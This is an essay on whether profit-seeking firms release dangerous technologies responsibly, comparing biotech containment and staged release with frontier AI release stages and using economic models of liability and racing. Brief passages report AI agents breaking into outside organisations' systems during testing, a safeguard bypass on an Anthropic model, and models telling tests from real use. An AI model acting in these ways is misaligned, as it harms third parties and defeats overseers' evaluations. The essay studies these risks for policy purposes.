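# Can for-profit companies release dangerous technologies responsibly? Biotechnology oversight and frontier AI

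## What release means for an organism and for an AI model

Companies that engineer living organisms and companies that train large AI models both make products that can injure people who never bought them, and the company that stands to profit often has a large say in when a product is ready. Governments have responded to the risks from organisms with laboratory containment rules, licences for dangerous pathogens and permits for releasing engineered organisms. Most risk management for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is still voluntary, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

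A company might spend a few hundred million dollars on one product, such as a soil bacterium that feeds nitrogen to maize or an AI model that finds security flaws in software better than nearly any human. Even if the product works, it could do serious damage, mostly to people with no connection to the company, and nobody can say exactly how likely that is. More testing would reduce the risk, but it takes months, and the company has to keep paying its staff while earning nothing until release. Will it wait long enough, and if not, who should make it wait?

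### What the company owes its shareholders

The law comes close to obliging a company to make as much money as it can. People often overstate this obligation slightly when they argue that it will keep companies from releasing dangerous technologies responsibly.

Delaware law governs many large American companies, and the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on a related question in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* in April 2024. A Meta shareholder argued that investors typically hold shares across the whole economy, so directors serve them badly when one company profits by harming everyone else, and therefore have a duty to avoid such activities. The court rejected this theory. Morris James' *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg, et al* (2024), a law firm's case note, describes Delaware's rule as the "single-firm model", under which directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one corporation.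 Orrick, the firm that defended Meta's board, describes the duty as maximising the corporation's long-term value in *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024).

The word "long-term" gives directors considerable discretion. They can hold a product back for a year because a disaster would ruin the company. But their duty to shareholders does not require them to consider harm that never affects the company through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

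A company does not have to pursue profit alone. The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a case about the religious objections of family-owned businesses, rejects the claim that a corporation's purpose is "simply to make money". States let corporations pursue any lawful purpose, but this helps only where the people in control want to use that freedom. The requirement that the purpose be lawful probably matters more. Once a statute forbids release without a permit, directors no longer have to choose between caution and their shareholders' interests.

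Economists call the harm that never comes back to the company an externality, meaning a cost of an activity that falls on people who are neither its seller nor its buyer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, illustrates this with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances. The driver chose the car and can buy a different make next time, but a pedestrian at the crossing never dealt with Volkswagen and so can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

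### The stages an organism passes through

In the broad sense, an organism or AI model is released when it leaves its developer's containment, whether the developer intended it or not. Biotechnology law has more precise terms for this than AI policy does, so this section starts there.

An engineered organism begins in contained use, which means work behind physical and procedural barriers meant to keep it from people and the environment. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), which covers engineered micro-organisms, applies the term to everything from culture and storage to transport and disposal. It sorts the work into four classes by risk, much as American laboratories operate at one of four biosafety levels. The legal definition requires measures that "limit" contact with the public, so some contact may still occur. In normal operation, the staff bear the risk. Outsiders also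 face it after an accident, which the directive defines as a significant and unintended release. Unless that happens, the company can still eliminate the organism by destroying its cultures.

The organism is then tested outside the barriers. A crop or soil microbe goes into a field trial, which puts the surrounding land and the people nearby at some risk. A medicine that contains an engineered organism goes into a clinical trial, where most of the risk falls on the patients who volunteer and anyone they might pass the organism to. These steps are partly reversible, since a company can dig up a test plot but can't recover pollen that has already blown away.

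The last stage is commercial release. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) defines "placing on the market" as making the organism available to third parties, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The inclusion of free releases is relevant to AI, where companies give away some of their most consequential products. Once an organism is on the market, everyone who shares an ecosystem with it is exposed, which can include people in countries that never approved it.

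The same directive sets out a "step by step" principle for moving between the stages. A company may loosen containment and increase the scale of release only if evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next one is safe. This is staged release in the strict sense. A public authority must also consent before any deliberate release.

### The stages an AI model passes through

The law sets no similar stages for releasing an AI model, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale. Based on these scales, release can be divided into five stages, including the period before anyone outside the developer has access.

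The developer first trains the model by running enormous quantities of text, images and other data through it for weeks or months and adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly parts of the network connect. For most of this time the model affects nobody, and the company can delete it. The exception is a model that can act on computers while its developer trains or tests it. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing.

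The next stage is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company before or without public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research. A model that writes code or runs experiments for its developer is worth money from the first day, so the premise that a company earns nothing before release starts to fail. *AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that these gains could eventually far exceed the income from selling access, in which case a company might keep its best systems to itself indefinitely. This is a forecast, and the report acknowledges that there was little public evidence to draw on. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that these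 deployments already face limited external oversight. The corresponding stage for an engineered microbe is contained use, which has its own directive in Europe.

In the limited-access stage, the company lets selected outsiders use the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at cybersecurity, to a consortium of technology companies and withheld it from everyone else. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices from $8 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), so this stage also earns revenue. It puts at risk the partners and anyone a careless or compromised partner could harm.

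When a company offers public access through its own servers, any customer can use the model, but the weights stay on machines the company controls. Researchers call the general approach structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that users reach the model through a controlled interface, which lets the developer enforce rules, watch for misuse and revoke access. One model can be at two stages of release at once. For example, Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas.

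The final stage, which many models never reach, is open weights, where the company publishes the model's trained parameters. Anyone, including people who intend harm, can then copy the model, run it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

Set beside each other, the two sequences line up only roughly.

| Organism | AI model | Who bears the risk | Can the company reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
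| Contained use | Training | Staff; outsiders if containment fails | Yes, unless something has escaped |
| Contained use | Internal deployment | Staff, and anyone the company's own systems can reach | Yes, unless something has escaped |
| Field trial or clinical trial | Limited access | Trial participants and neighbours; partners and those they could harm | Partly for organisms; for models, access but not past harm |
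| No close equivalent | Public access through the company's servers | Users and anyone they could harm | Access yes, past harm no |
| Commercial release | Open weights | Potentially everyone, across borders | Rarely for organisms that spread; no for weights |

The fourth row differs from the others. An AI company that sells access to a model through its servers can more or less switch it off for everyone at once, which a seed company cannot do with living plants it has sold to millions of farmers.

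### Why reversibility matters most

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw an AI model from public use within days of launch. The company released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for all users. It restored access on 1 July with an improved filter. This account comes from Anthropic's own *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), where the company maintains that the bypass exposed no unique dangerous capability.

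No government order could have done that to a model with open weights. Hosting sites can take the files down, which puts off casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a motivated person can still find a copy that someone stored or uploaded elsewhere. Repairs fail for the same reason. A company that hosts its model can push a fix to every user at once, while the publisher of open weights can only offer one. (The benefits come from the same property. Researchers can inspect an open model, small-language communities can adapt it, and a hospital could run it without sending patient data to anyone.)

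Organisms can spread after release by reproducing, much as a downloaded AI model can spread by being copied. The European Union's release directive warns that living organisms, whether released in large or small amounts, may reproduce and cross national frontiers, and that the effects may be irreversible. A small release therefore does not guarantee a small exposure, and neither does a single download of a model. The directive also calls for means of retrieving organisms in the event of severe risk, which suggests that retrieval is not routine.

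Whether a company can reverse a release should dominate the decision to make it. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw does $2 million of damage a week to outsiders, and someone notices after five weeks. If the company can withdraw the product, the damage stops at about $10 million. If it can't, the total keeps climbing until somebody finds another remedy. A company can therefore be somewhat wrong about a reversible step and learn from use, but it needs the evidence before it takes an irreversible one. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first give access to auditors and then to a small group, but the publication itself can't be done gradually.

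Organisms and model weights differ in how they spread and persist after release. An organism spreads without help, but it can also die out, and many engineered crops would probably not last long without a farmer. Weights do not weaken with age, but they do nothing until somebody runs them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from practical access because serving a model takes computing infrastructure, which not everyone who downloads the weights will have.

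Access through servers is also only partly reversible. Withdrawing a model does not undo harm already done, and most of that harm could happen in a single day. Theft would turn a closed model into an open one without anyone deciding to release it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A company may also be unwilling to withdraw a model that its customers pay for. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under a government order, which is weak evidence about whether a company would do so unprompted.

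### Three claims to test

The argument that governments should treat AI companies like biotechnology companies depends on three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

- **Profit-seeking firms under-invest in safety.** The externality argument predicts this wherever harm to outsiders does not return to the company as a cost, and Bengio and colleagues judge that AI developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. But customers avoid products they know to be unsafe, courts award damages, and the people who run companies often care what their products do. Askell and colleagues analyse firms as pure profit-seekers only as a kind of worst case, and do not find the picture plausible.

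- **Biotechnology oversight restrains release effectively.** The European directives show that strict rules exist on paper. Whether such rules reach every private firm that handles dangerous organisms, and whether they stop bad releases or mostly delay good ones, depends on how they have worked in practice.

- **Similar oversight could work for frontier AI.** An authority would need the power to refuse before the irreversible step, and tests good enough to justify a refusal. At present the power mostly lies elsewhere: *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that the main proposals for graded release all describe decisions a developer makes about its own interface. The tests are in doubt as well. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before deployment. Regulators of field trials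 do not have to worry that the maize knows it is in one.

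## Why a profit-seeking firm spends too little on preventing catastrophe

A company will spend too little on safety whenever it stands to lose less from a disaster than society as a whole does. This is true even if it has no rivals, is neither greedy nor careless, and has managers who understand the risk perfectly. The shortfall can be large, and racing between firms adds a further problem.

### A firm with no rivals

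Suppose a company is about to release a product that could cause one enormous disaster. It can make the disaster less likely by spending money on safety before release. Call this spending s, and include in it the income the company gives up while it tests. With no spending at all, the probability of disaster is p₀. The first dollars do the most good, since the company can start with the cheap fixes, so a reasonable formula for the probability is

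p(s) = p₀ · e^(−s/k)

Every k dollars spent on safety divides the risk by e (about 2.7), so a higher k means safety is more expensive. If the disaster happens, society loses H in total, but the company can lose at most A, roughly its total value.

The company picks the s that makes its own expected cost, s + p(s)·A, as small as possible. It keeps spending until one more dollar would save it exactly one dollar of expected losses. That happens when (p₀·A/k)·e^(−s/k) = 1, which rearranges to

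s = k · ln(p₀·A/k)

At that point the residual risk, the probability of disaster despite the safety measures, is k/A. Someone choosing for society as a whole would do the same calculation with H in place of A and accept a residual risk of only k/H. The company's residual risk is therefore too high by a factor of H/A.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p₀ is 1%, k is $1bn, H is $5,000bn and A is $400bn. The company spends $1bn × ln 4, or about $1.4bn, and leaves a residual risk of 0.25% (1 in 400). Society would want it to spend $1bn × ln 50, or about $3.9bn, which would leave a risk of 0.02% (1 in 5,000), so the company's residual risk is 12.5 times what society would want.

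This company spends more than a billion dollars on prevention and removes three quarters of the danger, and its managers could sincerely believe that they take safety seriously. But it won't spend another $2.5bn to reduce the expected harm to society by $11.5bn, because most of that benefit would go to other people.

The factor H/A doesn't depend on p₀ or k, so you can estimate it without knowing how likely the disaster is. But it does depend on the shape of the curve. If doubling the safety budget always halved the risk, for example, the company's residual risk would be too high by a factor of about 3.5, the square root of 12.5. So you can trust the conclusion that the risk is too high more than the estimate of how much.

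When p₀·A is smaller than k, even the first dollar spent on safety saves the company less than a dollar, so the company spends nothing. With these numbers, any company worth less than $100bn would spend nothing.

### When the company might escape blame

The example so far assumes that the company loses everything in a disaster. Suppose instead that courts hold it liable only half the time, and that it loses nothing otherwise. A disaster then costs it $200bn on average, so it spends $1bn × ln 2, or about $0.7bn, on safety. The residual risk doubles to 0.5%, 25 times what society would accept. If the chance of liability halves again, to 25%, the company spends nothing on safety.

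| Who chooses | Average loss they count | Safety spending | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $5,000bn | $3.9bn | 0.02% |
| Company, certain to be liable | $400bn | $1.4bn | 0.25% |
| Company, liable half the time | $200bn | $0.7bn | 0.5% |
| Company, liable a quarter of the time | $100bn | Nothing | 1% |

Lawyers and economists had tended to group firms that can't pay damages with firms that never get caught. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, proposes treating them separately. The distinction is useful because a company with ample money can still escape liability if nobody can prove that it caused the harm.

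This could easily happen with AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a specific design choice, partly because companies don't fully disclose how they manage risk. Responsibility is also divided among the developer, the business that built an application on the model, and the user. They conclude only that nobody yet knows how well existing liability law will work in these cases, so the 50% in the example illustrates the uncertainty and is not an estimate.

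### The judgment-proof problem

Law and economics scholars have long studied the cap on what the company can lose. A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damage it could cause, so the threat of liability cannot fully deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is an influential formal analysis of how such firms behave. Shavell explains that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because either way they lose all they have.

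Shavell argues that this leads firms to take too little care, as in the calculation above, and to go ahead with activities that should not happen at all. His example of the second mistake is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that decides to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility considers only the $100 million it could lose.

The invented company makes the second mistake too. Its own expected cost of releasing the product is about $2.4bn, with $1.4bn in safety spending and $1bn in expected losses. Society's expected cost is $13.9bn. If the product is worth $8bn and the company collects all of that value, it will release the product and leave society about $6bn worse off on average. With $3.9bn of safety spending, the same product would have left society about $3bn better off. A ban would therefore also be a mistake if there were some way to get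 the company to spend that much on safety.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell finds that judgment-proof firms, which can't pay for all the harm they could cause, behave better under negligence because they escape liability completely if they take proper care. He shows that a firm will take proper care under this rule even when its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm it could cause.

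For the invented company, "somewhat smaller" still means assets of roughly $1,800bn, the point at which proper care would become the cheaper option. Taking proper care would cost it $3.9bn, while spending $1.4bn and risking ruin costs it $2.4bn on average, so it will choose to be negligent. As MacMinn (2002) notes in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell's model treats care as requiring effort but not money. A company's care mostly does cost money, which leaves less for victims to claim, though Shavell considered this effect unimportant.

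There is evidence that real firms behave roughly like this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about frontier AI, reports that studies of environmental liability, covering long-term industrial hazards and drilling, find strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect.

A frontier AI developer has far more to lose than a small drilling company, but its incentive to prevent harm depends on how its assets compare with the harm it could do. Shavell notes that spoiled food or a drug with bad side effects could exhaust the assets of even a large enterprise. Askell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI and expect that companies might give too little weight to catastrophic failures if their ability to pay caps what those failures cost them. One possible remedy is to require firms to buy insurance, since they have little reason to buy it voluntarily. A person with $30,000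 who could cause a $100,000 loss, for example, would spend seven tenths of the premium for full coverage on losses they would never have paid.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

Customers can push a company towards safety only if they can tell whether a product is safe. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an AI coding assistant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing each customer $10,000, an expected loss of $10. The company could halve that risk for $4 per customer. Customers who understood the improvement would pay up to $5 extra for it, so the company could earn up to $1 more per customer by making it. But if customers can't tell the two versions apart, they will pay the same price for either, and the company saves $4 per customer by not reducing the risk.

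Most AI buyers cannot evaluate the product for themselves. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who cannot evaluate aviation software. Neural networks are especially hard to evaluate because even specialists struggle to explain why a network produced a particular output.

Buyers can learn a lot about faults that appear every week by watching which products fail, but they learn very little about rare disasters this way. At a residual risk of 0.25%, a company that spends far too little on prevention will still have a clean record 399 times out of 400, and nobody could distinguish it by its record from one that spends the right amount. If the disaster is irreversible, buyers find out which company was careless too late for the information to be much use.

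### Developers who are too optimistic

The company might also be wrong about the risk. Suppose the true p₀ is 1%, as before, but the company believes it is 0.5%. It will spend $0.7bn and think it has cut the risk to 0.25%, when the true figure is 0.5%. Underestimating the risk by half therefore has the same effect as halving the chance of liability. A company that does this and also expects to escape liability half the time will spend nothing.

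Askell and colleagues warn that over-confident AI companies may skip important precautions or release systems that cause unintended harm. They add that the risk is hard to measure even for people who understand the technology, because nobody can test a model on every possible input. This argument doesn't establish that AI developers are over-confident.

There is some reason to suspect that companies underestimate the dangers of their own technology. People who think a technology is too dangerous to build mostly don't start companies to build it, so the people who decide on release are probably more optimistic than average. But people who work with a technology every day may notice dangers that the public has never heard of. A company's view of the risk could therefore make its underspending on prevention either worse or better, depending on the company.

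### The case that the market pays for safety

All of this could give the impression that companies spend money on safety only when the law forces them to, which is plainly false. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that firms would often make their products safer even if injured customers could never sue. A dangerous product loses sales or sells for less, and one with a reputation for safety can gain them. They think this pressure is strongest for widely sold products such as cars and medicines, because problems with these attract attention quickly. (One of the two is the same Shavell who analysed the judgment-proof problem, so this isn't a dispute between rival schools.)

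They also cite studies of several widely sold products, none of which found that product liability measurably increased safety. One explanation is that customers and regulators had already raised safety to about the level that liability would have achieved. This supports the market case, but how much customers contributed is hard to determine, since cars and medicines face detailed safety regulation, much more than frontier AI does.

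Companies face pressure from more than their customers. Askell and colleagues argue that a company that expects to deal with the same buyers and regulators for years has good reason to protect its reputation. Employees at technology companies have also objected publicly to some uses of their work. Companies sometimes even ask for regulation. Microsoft called for facial recognition rules that would require firms, including itself, to invest in reducing the technology's risks.

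Even a fairly weak concern for outsiders can reduce the risk considerably. If the invented company's directors valued each dollar of harm to outsiders at ten cents, they would act as if a disaster would cost $860bn, which is the company's own $400bn plus a tenth of everyone else's $4,600bn. They would spend about $2.2bn on prevention, and the residual risk would fall to 0.12%, less than half of what it was. The extra caution would cost shareholders only about $0.2bn on average, because it also protects the company. The risk would still be nearly six times what society would want.

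Another argument is that a large enough disaster would hurt the company's own managers and customers, so they would have their own reasons to prevent it. Askell and colleagues accept this but rightly think that companies could still give such failures too little weight. A manager who might die in a catastrophe has a very strong reason to avoid it, but the manager's life is one among perhaps millions, so the private loss is still far smaller than the total loss.

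Work on everyday faults might also reduce the rare ones. Training a model to refuse requests for help with ordinary crimes could make it more likely to refuse requests for help with a weapon. This is plausible for some safety measures but much less so for others. Customers gain little from protection against theft of a model's weights, for example, because the product works just as well for them if someone steals a copy.

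Victims who never dealt with the company, like the pedestrian in the Volkswagen example, exert none of these pressures. Polinsky and Shavell give the examples of fishermen whose waters a company has polluted with oil and homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes. They therefore think the case for holding firms liable is stronger for harm to such strangers than for harm to customers.

### A model of the AI supply chain

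The most detailed attempt to apply the market case to AI is a theoretical paper, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). It examines how much safety work profit alone would fund when one company trains a language model and several competing firms build products on it. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives somebody bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

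The model provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over a fee for using the model. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add, and finally the agencies compete for business.

In this setting the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, and an agency with lower costs can take business from its rivals. The agency counts that business as a gain, although it has only moved from one firm to another. For example, suppose there are five agencies, their services are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable accident costs. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the agencies aim for about 50% more safety investment than would maximise the industry's profit.

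Safety investment can exceed what the industry's profit requires and still be too low. With the same numbers, the agencies aim slightly below the level that would maximise the combined benefit to firms and consumers. Tsoy's main measure of that benefit also doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy finds that stronger competition can lower total safety investment, because it leaves the agencies with less profit to protect.

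The provider, however, may invest too little in safety, even where the agencies would collectively be happy to pay for more. Its safety work improves every agency's product at once, but it bargains with each agency separately and receives only part of the gain. Frontier AI developers are in this position whenever they sell access to other businesses. The basic version of the model assumes that the provider bears no direct cost from accidents, but relaxing this assumption may not help much. If a regulator only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody's safety investment changes.

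Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk and considers only lower-impact errors, so the reassuring half of the result applies only to those errors. In the model, accidents increase in proportion to use, and each agency therefore faces a steady series of losses that it can observe and afford. No single accident comes close to exceeding what an agency owns, so the judgment-proof problem never arises. The model gives a good reason to expect competing businesses to fix chatbots that embarrass them, but it was never meant to predict what a developer would spend to prevent a disaster.

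### Which harms the market handles

Market pressure works well when harm is frequent, visible and falls on customers, as with the travel agency's chatbot. The agency finds out about the mistakes, its customers can go elsewhere, and it can easily afford the damage. It therefore has roughly as much to lose as everyone else does, so A is close to H and the company's choice is close to society's.

Many harms meet only some of these conditions. AI-generated sexual images made without the subject's consent can be frequent and visible, but Bengio and colleagues use them as an example of a market failure because the victims bear costs that the product's price does not include. When a product slowly injures its own users, the victims are customers, but they may not discover the cause for years, and until then they keep buying it.

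The market gives a company the least incentive to prevent harms that are rare, vast and suffered by people who aren't its customers. Because such harms are rare, the company has no bad record for buyers to notice. It can't pay for damage on that scale, and the victims can't stop buying from a company they never bought from. The escape of an engineered pathogen from a laboratory would be a harm of this kind, and so would an AI model helping someone to build one. A good record on everyday faults is weak evidence about how a company handles these risks, since a developer with such a record could still be spending $1.4bn on preventing catastrophe when it ought to be spending $3.9bn.

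## What competition and financial pressure do to safety

Even a company with no rivals spends too little on preventing a disaster, because most of the harm would fall on other people. A rival also gives it a reason to hurry. Engineers who spend a week testing a product can't spend that week improving it, and if the first company to finish takes most of the market, that week could cost the company far more than their wages.

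Competition can also leave the companies themselves worse off. A company without competitors that underspends on safety at least serves its own shareholders, but companies in a race might all prefer to go slower and still be unable to. Several AI companies describe their own position in roughly this way.

### Why cutting corners pays in a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe a simple model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, the "enmity", measures how much the team minds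 losing.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e to the team if the AI works, which happens with probability s, so the expected gain is s·e·ε/µ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

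Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which gives

s = µ/(e·n), and a disaster risk of 1 − µ/(e·n)

If µ is at least e·n, every team chooses total safety. When µ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 75% with four. If e is halved, meaning the teams mind losing half as much, the chance falls to zero with two teams and 50% with four.

A team's carelessness does damage only if that team wins. In a crowded race it probably won't win, so it gives the danger less weight, while the advantage from a little extra speed stays the same. When µ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting, so a team gains little by being reckless and the risk falls.

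These percentages are not forecasts. In the modeled race, every precaution slows a team down. That assumption is too pessimistic for safety work that also makes a product more useful.

### Racing for a prize nobody should want

A more recent model replaces the abstract safety level with a budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits everyone, but it slows the firm down and makes it less likely to reach AGI first.

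If a fixed pool of industry resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes towards speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous.

The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. An example with invented numbers shows why racing can be rational even when the expected value is negative. Suppose the winner earns $100bn if its AGI is safe, every firm loses $200bn in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 40% whoever wins. Winning is worth 0.6 × $100bn − 0.4 × $200bn, or −$20bn, so every firm would prefer a world in which nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, losing the race is worth −$80bn, so the firm is $60bn better off winning. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where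 she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda likewise explains that the catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part.

If the disaster instead costs each firm $2,000bn, winning is worth −$740bn and losing −$800bn, so the advantage of winning is still $60bn. A loss that everyone shares cancels out when a firm compares winning with losing, so firms race as if the risk did not exist, however large it is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this its central argument.

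The size of the disaster drops out of a firm's decision completely only if its rival is certain to finish and the rival's product would be just as dangerous. If slowing down makes rivals slow down too, the size matters. It also matters if a firm believes it is the safer developer, as every firm in the race could, but this belief makes the race worse. A firm that expects a 30% chance of disaster if it wins and a 40% chance if its rival wins has more reason to race the worse the disaster would be.

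### Ways out of the race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. The extra resources also lower the risk of doom when AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical market size, but raise it if the number is above. A plausible explanation is that a firm with few rivals expects to win something worth protecting, so it spends part of any extra money on safety, while firms in a crowded field spend most of it on developing AGI faster. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market and increase it in a small one.

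The paper finds that several other policies can help in some circumstances:

- A firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer programme. Its competitors should then slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off.
- The industry can consolidate. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda suggesting that governments might combine fewer competitors with more support for each, so that firms have room for both safety and new capabilities.
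- A government can enter the race with a project that puts safety ahead of speed. This offers a safer route to the technology and encourages the private firms to be more careful.

All of this assumes that being first is enormously valuable, that a catastrophe is possible, and that money spent on speed is unavailable for safety. If the company that finishes second earns nearly as much as the first, companies have much less reason to race.

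A lab that slows down alone may reduce the risk of catastrophe, but in one model a rule that binds every lab reduces it more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs choosing how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. If they race, they pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. These results need caution because the inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as illustrative.

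Gan finds an alternative to such a rule. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, however, labs publish after a delay and keep some research private, and published discoveries also reach foreign rivals.

### Where the models disagree

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of firms a year before he co-wrote the NBER paper. In his model, each player decides how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but the least careful player determines the risk for everyone. A lone developer is the safest, two rivals are the worst, and further rivals reduce recklessness. With many competitors, a slightly stronger product is less likely to decide who wins, so players gain less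 by loosening their restrictions. His formula implies that further rivals reduce recklessness only when players value winning less than they fear the catastrophe. If they value winning more, a third rival makes things worse.

Armstrong and colleagues find an exception to their main result: adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and skill mattering a great deal (µ = 5), their formulas give a disaster risk of 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When skill matters less (µ = 1), going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

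Competition can also delay a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantages of moving first can cause premature deployment, but that a firm may instead wait to learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense. The usual account of a race leaves out this second possibility, which seems most relevant to firms that would gain little by being first.

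Researchers also disagree about whether secrecy makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, while Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy makes restraint harder. The results differ largely because of timing. Teams in the older model choose their safety level once, so the main effect of information is to show them when the race is close. The two firms in the newer model can speed up or pause at any moment and respond to each other. A firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before the other reacts, so it is more tempted to break an informal truce.

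Fudenberg and Koh also show that two selfish firms can restrain themselves without any government. When the risk of disaster is low, they race. When it is intermediate, they might race or keep pace with safety research, and when it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome.

A risk low enough for both firms to prefer racing can still be high for everyone else. Suppose (with invented numbers) that profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, that safety research advances half as fast as the firms can, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research. The paper's formula then implies that the firms prefer racing forever to pacing forever unless the risk exceeds 5% a year. At 4% a year, both firms would still rather race, even though the chance of disaster within a decade is about one in three, because they would lose only their future profits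 in a disaster. An agreement between companies can stop them from racing when it is against their own interests, but it doesn't make them count the harm to everyone else.

So the models do not show that fewer firms are always safer. Their results are more consistent on what makes a race dangerous, which is a large reward for being slightly ahead combined with precautions that take time.

### Evidence from other industries

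Nobody can compare AI disaster rates under different market conditions, but economists have studied what happens to safety in other industries when a company's owners or finances change. The results are mixed.

When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, on measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse, and on some measures it improved. The reactors that were sold also generated more electricity.

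Private equity ownership of nursing homes seems to have increased patient deaths. Private equity funds buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) used Medicare records to study nursing homes that these funds had bought. The homes took in healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would make them look safer than they were. The study therefore used how far each patient lived from the nearest facilities, which influences where people go but should not otherwise affect their survival. For patients whose choice depended on distance, going to a private equity home raised short-term mortality by about 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell.

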